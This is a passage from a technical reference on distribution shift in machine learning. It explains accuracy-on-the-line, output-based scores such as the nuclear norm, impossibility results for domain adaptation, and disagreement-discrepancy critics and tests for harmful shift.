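The deviation from this line is at most (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d) with probability 1 − δ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a source accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.64. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives a target probit of 1.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

Distance and accuracy can be only weakly linked in high dimensions, as the random movement shows. Suppose α and γ are 1, so that this movement is the whole shift, and it is four standard deviations long. The TV between each class's old and new inputs is then 0.95. But in 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction that matters to a linear classifier. With 95% probability, the probit changes by at most 0.034, which changes a source accuracy of 95% by less than half a point.

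Some shifts do not produce a line. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gave an R² of only 0.44. The simple model predicts a line if the shift only rescales the covariance of the inputs, and when Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Models trained on other data could also fall off the line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training formed a separate line closer to the diagonal, whereas those trained further on CIFAR-10 fell on the original line.

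A developer needs labels from the target distribution to measure the line before using it. Even without those labels, the result gives reason to expect that, among several models trained on the same data, the one with the highest source accuracy will also be best in deployment. An input distance doesn't help choose among these models because it is the same for all of them.

### Distances between a model's outputs

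A distance can take account of the whole model if it compares the model's *outputs*. Deng and Zheng returned to the problem with others in Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, which tests 12 scores that a developer can compute from a classifier's predicted probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Two of the scores are distances:

- *Class transport distance* compares how often the model predicts each class with how often each class should occur, which the tests take to be equally often. All classes count as equally far apart, so this is the TV between the two sets of shares.
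- *Confidence optimal transport* assigns each input to a class so that every class receives its expected share. Assigning an input to a class costs 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that class, and the distance is the lowest possible average cost.

The confidence optimal transport distance is 1 minus the average confidence if every input can be assigned to the class that the model finds most probable. If the model predicts some classes too often, some inputs must be assigned to less probable classes, and the distance grows. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and a failing model answers "cat" with 90% confidence for every image. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. Confidence optimal transport assigns half of the images to "dog", at a distance of 0.9, and half to "cat", at a distance of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which matches the true error of 50%.

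The best score overall, the *nuclear norm*, also reflects both properties. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, scaled to be at most 1. The table has one row per input and one column per class. With ten classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain about every input and predicts all classes equally often, 0.32 if it is certain but always predicts the same class, and 0.1 if it gives every class the same probability for every input.

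Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and accuracy across many shifted datasets, most of them synthetic corruptions. The table shows R² averaged over all models, and R² on corrupted ImageNet images for two models, ConvNeXt and CLIP. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class.

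| Score | Average | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.543 | 0.930 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.891 | 0.409 | 0.958 |
| Class transport distance | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.991 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.967 | 0.989 |

Confidence alone worked well for some networks and badly for others, while the two distances were much more consistent. R² measures only the fit, so these figures do not show how large the prediction error would be for a new kind of shift. Deng and colleagues partly checked this by adding natural test sets to the same plots. These sets lay close to the line for the corruptions when the nuclear norm was used, but sketches and ObjectNet (a set of photographs that controls for common biases) lay some way off it with thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences.

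This steadiness depends on an assumption about how the labels are distributed. When Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others in the corrupted ImageNet data, class transport distance was no longer related to accuracy. Confidence optimal transport and the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence was unaffected by the imbalance.

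*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found a similar advantage for optimal transport outside image classification. It compared average confidence with POT, an estimator that uses the training label distribution as its reference. The error of average confidence was more sensitive to how far the detector's predicted label distribution had moved from that reference. POT's error showed no clear dependence on this distance and mostly stayed below 0.1. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, such methods suit shifts that preserve the labels, such as faults in the data pipeline, and researchers have mostly studied label-free estimation under strong assumptions about the source of the shift.

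### Misled models that stay confident

A model's confidence predicts lost accuracy poorly if the shift makes the model wrong without making it unsure. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a severe case in vision-language models that answer questions about images. They asked 40 open models whether an object was in a picture. Some questions were misleading because the scene suggested an object that was absent, or because text in the picture contradicted what the picture showed.

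Source accuracy was an unreliable predictor here. Across 18 models, error on questions about random objects had a rank correlation of −0.15 with how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested. Confidence was also unreliable in some cases. With a sentence pasted onto the image denying that a visible object was there, the misled models' average confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.86. Using thresholded confidence to pick the best of 30 models could select one whose error was, on average, more than 40 points higher than the best model's.

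Their alternative combines a measure of the shift with a measure of the model:

predicted error = source error + reliance × shift.

The *shift* is the share of deployment questions on which a cue, such as pasted text, is misleading. A detector estimates it from unlabeled images. The *reliance* is the extra error the model makes when the cue misleads. Mohammad and Younis measure it once, by editing 100 source images. The predicted loss of accuracy is shift times reliance, summed over the cues. As in the photograph example, this depends on the direction of the shift and the model's sensitivity to it, and a distance between inputs captures neither.

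In one test on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and text, a unit of shift added 0.31 to one model's predicted error and 0.04 to another's. The second model therefore scored better, and its true error was lower, at 48.8% against 53.8%. On the pasted sentences, the model chosen by the score was within 3 points of the best model. Mohammad and Younis registered further tests in advance, on new images from two large photo collections where most questions were misleading. In those tests, the model chosen by the score had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by source error.

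On COCO images, the new score did not improve on source error, contrary to prediction. It was also not clearly better than the best output-based score, the nuclear norm, which had about the same worst-case result across the benchmark's eight groups of tests. Unlike the nuclear norm, the new score does not require running every candidate model on the deployment data. However, the detector needs 650 to 1,200 labeled deployment examples for calibration, and someone has to know which cues might mislead. The score often ranked models well, but it overestimated the error itself, and on COCO the estimate was several times too high.

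## What can be guaranteed without deployment labels

Theorem 2, the bound that adds the joint error λ to the source error and half of d_HΔH, gives a guarantee when both the distance and λ are small. A developer without deployment labels can estimate the distance but not λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either a small λ or a small distance.

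### Similar inputs, opposite labels

Suppose the source distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points among 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, and the target distribution is uniform over the even-numbered ones. The models in H are thresholds, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cutoffs, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. Each point has probability 0.001 under its own distribution, so half of d_HΔH is only 0.001, although total variation (TV) is 1.

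Suppose no input occurs in both the source and target distributions, and every source point has the label 0. The target points might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because the distributions share no inputs. The learner also receives the same data in both cases. If the classifier it returns is wrong on a share a of the target points in one case, it is wrong on 1 − a of them in the other, so its target error is at least 50% in one of the two, however much data of this kind the learner has.

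Ben-David, Luu and colleagues extend the argument to every class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. Some researchers strengthen covariate shift by requiring the source to cover all target inputs, but this makes little difference in practice, because each even point can have a source probability so small that a training set of the available size almost certainly misses it.

### One good model for both distributions

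The other theorem keeps λ small but lets the distance be large. In its construction, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9, where source and deployment points alternate as before, so the deployment points can again have any labels without violating covariate shift.

The best threshold on source data is 0.7, with a source error of 10%. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the deployment sample, as Mansour and colleagues propose, gives all the weight to the examples above 0.9. These all have the label 1, so the learner picks the threshold that always predicts 1.

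| | Deployment labels all 1 | Deployment labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ½ d_HΔH | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target error without reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with reweighting | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting removes all the error in one case and causes it in the other, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. Every other algorithm has the same problem, because any classifier's errors in the two columns add up to 100%. Narrowing the top two stretches makes λ as small as we like without changing this.

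The second column is stranger because each deployment point has the opposite label from the source points next to it. The covariate shift assumption alone gives no reason to prefer either column, but assuming that nearby inputs have similar labels would rule out the second and justify reweighting.

### Coverage with too few samples

Both constructions work only if the source sample misses the deployment inputs. If the density ratio is at most 2, the target error of any model is at most twice its source error, but this bound is useful only for a model with a small source error. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that without such a model, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

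Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact statement. For any finite number N of possible inputs, there is a class with VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, from fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples, counting source and target examples together. This holds although the label rule is the same in both distributions, the density ratio is at most 2, and the learner knows that the class contains a model with no target error. With ε = δ = 0.1, a million possible inputs require at least 775 examples. Black-and-white images of 32 × 32 pixels have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, and the requirement is about 10¹⁵⁴.

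Even a simple task that meets these conditions can be hard to learn. A million inputs are split at random into two halves, one labeled 1 and the other 0. The source is uniform over all the inputs, and the target is uniform over one of the halves. The learner knows that all target inputs share a label and just has to find out which. It can do so only if an input appears in both the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample. With 500 examples in each sample, the expected number of such matches is 0.25, so 78% of the time there is none and the learner has to guess.

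Importance weighting would solve this task immediately if the learner knew the weights, which are 2 on one half and 0 on the other. The guarantee of Cortes and colleagues assumes known weights, but here learning them requires many samples. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, concludes that reweighting in general requires unrealistically large training samples.

However, most of these examples can be unlabeled. According to Ben-David and Urner, the labeled source sample can be its usual size if there are enough unlabeled target inputs. In the example, 100,000 deployment inputs cover about 9% of the million possible values, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of 50 labeled source examples matches a deployment input.

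Smooth labels also help. Ben-David describes a guarantee for a classifier that gives each deployment input the label of its nearest source example. Let φ(K) be the share of inputs that have some other input whose label probability differs by more than K times the distance between them. With m source examples in a d-dimensional unit cube, and a source that gives the relevant regions at least C times their target probability, the expected target error is at most

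2 × the best possible error + φ(K) + 4K (√d / C) m^(−1/(d+1))

for every K. The method uses no deployment data in training, but like the other guarantees for smooth label rules, it needs exponentially more data as the dimension grows.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists two remaining options, overlapping inputs or a known mathematical form for the label rule, and calls overlap implausible for images. For example, two hospitals with different X-ray equipment never produce the same picture.

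### Estimating accuracy is as hard as learning the labels

Estimating the current model's accuracy is generally no easier than improving the model. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its target accuracy if and only if the source distribution, the unlabeled target distribution and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible target label rule.

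Anyone who knows the labeling rule can calculate a classifier's error. To see why the rule is needed, suppose that two rules, A and B, both fit everything the developer knows. Consider the classifier that answers 1 wherever A gives the label 1 a higher probability than B does, and 0 elsewhere. Its error is lower under A than under B by the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the two rules give to the label 1. Calculating its error correctly therefore requires knowing which rule is true.

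The infection example from the start of this reference gives such a pair of rules. In the source population, 10% of people have the infection, and 80% of infected and 10% of uninfected people cough. A screening model flags everyone who coughs, and its source error is 11%. In deployment, 45% of people cough. There are two explanations:

- Under label shift, the infected share has risen to 50% and the disease causes the same symptoms as before. The model's error is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.
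- Under covariate shift, people cough more for some other reason, and a coughing person is as likely to have the infection as before (47%). The model's error is 0.45 × 53% + 0.55 × 2.4% = 25%.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two normal distributions. A method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other, and no amount of unlabeled data is enough to tell which one holds.

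*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures the remaining ambiguity by the entropy of the target labels under a probability distribution over the label rules that fit the observed source and target samples. This entropy gives a lower bound on the error of any learner. In the example with odd and even points, if the two sets of target labels are equally likely, each label has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two classes.

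### Training a critic against one model

In all the impossible cases, the labels change in a way that can't be detected from the source data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, assume that real labels are less adversarial than this. They also bound the error of one given model, whereas d_HΔH takes the worst case over every pair of models in H.

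The *disagreement discrepancy* of two models h and h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′),

or how much more often they disagree in deployment than in training. It can be negative. If y* is the true label rule, and is the same in both distributions, then by definition

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*).

The last term depends on unknown labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a *critic*, a second model that they train to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With n_P source and n_Q deployment inputs, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

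target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)).

With 10,000 inputs from each side and δ = 1%, the last term is 3.4 points.

To see the gain from fixing h, suppose a car turns on its headlights when the brightness of the scene is below a cutoff. Its training photographs have brightness 0 (night, headlights on) or 3 (day, headlights off), and its deployment photographs have brightness 1 or 2, equally often. Cutoffs just above 0 and just below 3 agree on all training photographs and disagree on all deployment ones, so half of d_HΔH is 1 and Theorem 2 gives no useful bound. But if the car's cutoff is 1.5, any critic that agrees with it on the training photographs disagrees with it on at most half of the deployment photographs, so the bound on its error is 50%. If the car's cutoff were 0.5, a critic with a cutoff of 2.5 would disagree with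 it on all of them, and the bound would rightly be 100%.

The assumption about the critic can fail when the critics are too simple. In the earlier headlight example, a model that distinguishes only bright from dark has a true error of 20% because it fails on snow, which needs headlights. If the critics also distinguish only bright from dark, the best critic always predicts "off". It disagrees with the model on 40% of photographs under Q and 30% under P, so the ceiling is 10%, which is below the true error. Critics that can place a threshold at any brightness level reach a discrepancy of 0.3, which gives a valid ceiling of 30%.

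Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so a developer cannot confirm it without labels. They argue for it on the grounds that the critic is trained to make a particular model appear inaccurate, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg used linear classifiers as critics, with either the network's features or its *logits*, the raw score for each class, as input. They tested these critics on 11 image datasets with natural and synthetic shifts, and with several training methods. The table compares the critics with the confidence-based predictions of the previous section, and leaves out models with domain-adversarial training. A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted.

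| Method | Average error, in points | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

A method that was equally likely to overestimate or underestimate accuracy would be safe about half of the time. The confidence-based methods were safe much less often, and they overestimated accuracy most when it was lowest. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct this by scaling or shifting the methods' predictions. They chose the adjustment that reached a target rate of safe predictions on all datasets but one, then tested it on the dataset they had left out. The adjusted methods came close to the target rate but did not reach it,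 and their average error was larger than the critic's.

The critic is safer partly because its estimates are pessimistic. Part of its 15-point error comes from the sampling term, which alone is at least 18 points when a shift has only 68 deployment images, as some did. Restricting the critic to fewer directions in feature space tightened the ceiling further, but with too few directions the ceiling became invalid.

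Rosenfeld and Garg expected their upper bound on deployment error to be less reliable for models trained with domain-adversarial methods. A critic with discrepancy Δ can serve as a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 by guessing "deployment" whenever it disagrees with the model. Training that makes features useless to domain classifiers therefore makes them useless to critics too, whether or not the model is accurate. For these models, the bound based on logits held only 75% of the time.

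### Better critics

Where source and deployment inputs overlap, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that the critic then disagrees more than necessary. To correct this, they train a domain classifier and multiply the disagreement loss on each deployment input by the estimated probability that the input came from Q, so that inputs that could equally well be source inputs count for less.

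In their tests, which added a dataset of online comments, the average error with logits fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of safe predictions also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ set to 1%, the ceiling now fails more often than it should. When it failed, it overestimated accuracy by only 2.9 points on average.

The change also requires assuming that the model makes no more mistakes in the overlapping region under Q than under P. The photograph classifier slightly violates this assumption. Day, dusk and night photographs contribute 5.8 points to its error under Q, up from 4.4 under P, because night photographs are more common under Q.

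Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so all these methods use a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found that minimizing such a loss may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function. On deployment inputs, the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg pushes the score of the model's class below the average score of the other classes, but the critic needs only one other class to score higher to disagree. With three or more classes, the critic that minimizes the loss can therefore agree with the model on inputs where disagreeing would have raised the discrepancy.

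With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and ten classes, the best critic agrees with the model wherever the source density is between 56% and 100% of the deployment density, even though disagreeing there would increase the discrepancy. Suppose one kind of photograph makes up 10% of the source and 15% of deployment. Disagreeing on it would add 5 points to the discrepancy, but the critic agrees, so the ceiling on deployment error comes out 5 points too low and can be mistaken for a good result.

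Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic assigns to the class the model predicts. The loss doesn't depend on how the critic spreads the remaining probability among the other classes. They prove that minimizing it, together with the standard loss on source inputs, leads to the largest discrepancy in the limit of unlimited data and unrestricted critics. The guarantee does not extend to the linear critics used in practice.

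They repeated the experiments of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Its advantage grew when they altered deployment images to widen the gap between the ceiling and the true error. With half of the images altered, it always found the largest discrepancy of the three losses compared. The resulting ceilings failed less often for most values of δ, but for small δ they still failed more often than δ allows. A better loss does not help when no critic in the class has as large a discrepancy as the true labels.

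### Testing for harmful shift

A critic can also decide when to raise an alarm. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test for harmful shift, the *Detectron*, which works as follows:

1. Train a critic to classify the labeled source data correctly and to disagree with the deployed model on N deployment inputs. Give each deployment input a weight of 1/(N + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more source example right.
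2. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagrees, train another critic on the rest, and repeat up to five times. Record the share of inputs on which any critic disagreed.
3. Do the same for 100 sets of N unseen *source* inputs.
4. Raise an alarm if the deployment share is higher than 95% of the source shares.

The idea is that source labels limit how much a critic can disagree on familiar inputs. If Q′ contains only day photographs, a critic that must classify day photographs correctly in training can hardly disagree on them in deployment, so the test should not flag a shift even though TV is 0.3.

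The table shows how often several tests detected three real shifts at a 5% false alarm rate. The Detectron row is for a variant that compares the entropy of the critics' combined predictions instead of counting disagreements.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
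| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Best of seven other methods | 33% | 74% | 42% | 89% | 15% | 98% |
| Detectron | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, and the heart disease data come from health systems in different countries. The Detectron needed far fewer inputs than the alternatives on Camelyon17 and heart disease, but it requires training many models.

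All three shifts lowered the models' accuracy, so the results show that the test detects harmful shifts but not that it ignores harmless ones. The magenta pixel could cause a false alarm, because a critic that changes its answers only when the corner is magenta would disagree with the deployed model on every deployment photograph, even if that model ignores the pixel. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may also miss harmful shifts if the class of models is too limited. They note that a model trained on light-skinned celebrities quickly triggers the alarm on images of other people. They say operators should respond to such alarms by collecting more diverse data, not just by withholding the model.

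The flaw that Marchant and colleagues identified also affects this test. On the heart disease data, which has five levels of severity, their loss raised the test's AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 inputs and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. With two classes, the old and new losses are equivalent.

### When the label rule changes

Critics, reweighting and harmful-shift tests all assume that the label rule stays the same. This assumption is safer for some kinds of data than for others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes input shifts as the prevalent kind of shift in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. It describes changes in the label rule as prevalent in tabular data about people, because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome.

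A missing variable can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a high income from their age, education and occupation, but the data don't include where they live. In every state, among people with one particular combination of age, education and occupation, 80% of those in cities and 20% of those elsewhere have a high income. In the training state, 70% of this group live in cities, so 62% have a high income. In the deployment state, 30% live in cities, so 38% have a high income. A model that predicts "high" for this group therefore has an error of 38% in training and 62% in deployment. If the data included whether people live in cities, this would be ordinary covariate shift.

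If the recorded inputs have the same distribution in both states, every input distance is zero, and so is the discrepancy for every possible critic. The bound is then 38% plus the sampling term. Mishra and Liu give a version of the bound that allows the rule to change, but it adds the unknown λ.

The evidence on how common such changes are is stronger for tables than for images. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* studies 7,650 shifts between places in three prediction tasks (income, mobility and public health coverage) built from US census survey data. It warns that the source data in such tasks may reveal little about the target. Chen and Xia's enzyme data fit the same pattern, since most of the loss came from the concept term. For images, the argument from consistent labeling covers only what people can see in the picture. It does not cover features that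 discard part of the image, which can change the label rule just as a missing column can.

Even a few deployment labels make these assumptions unnecessary. If a developer labels 200 randomly chosen deployment inputs, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true deployment error is, with 95% confidence, at most 8.7 percentage points above the error measured on that sample, whatever kind of shift has occurred.
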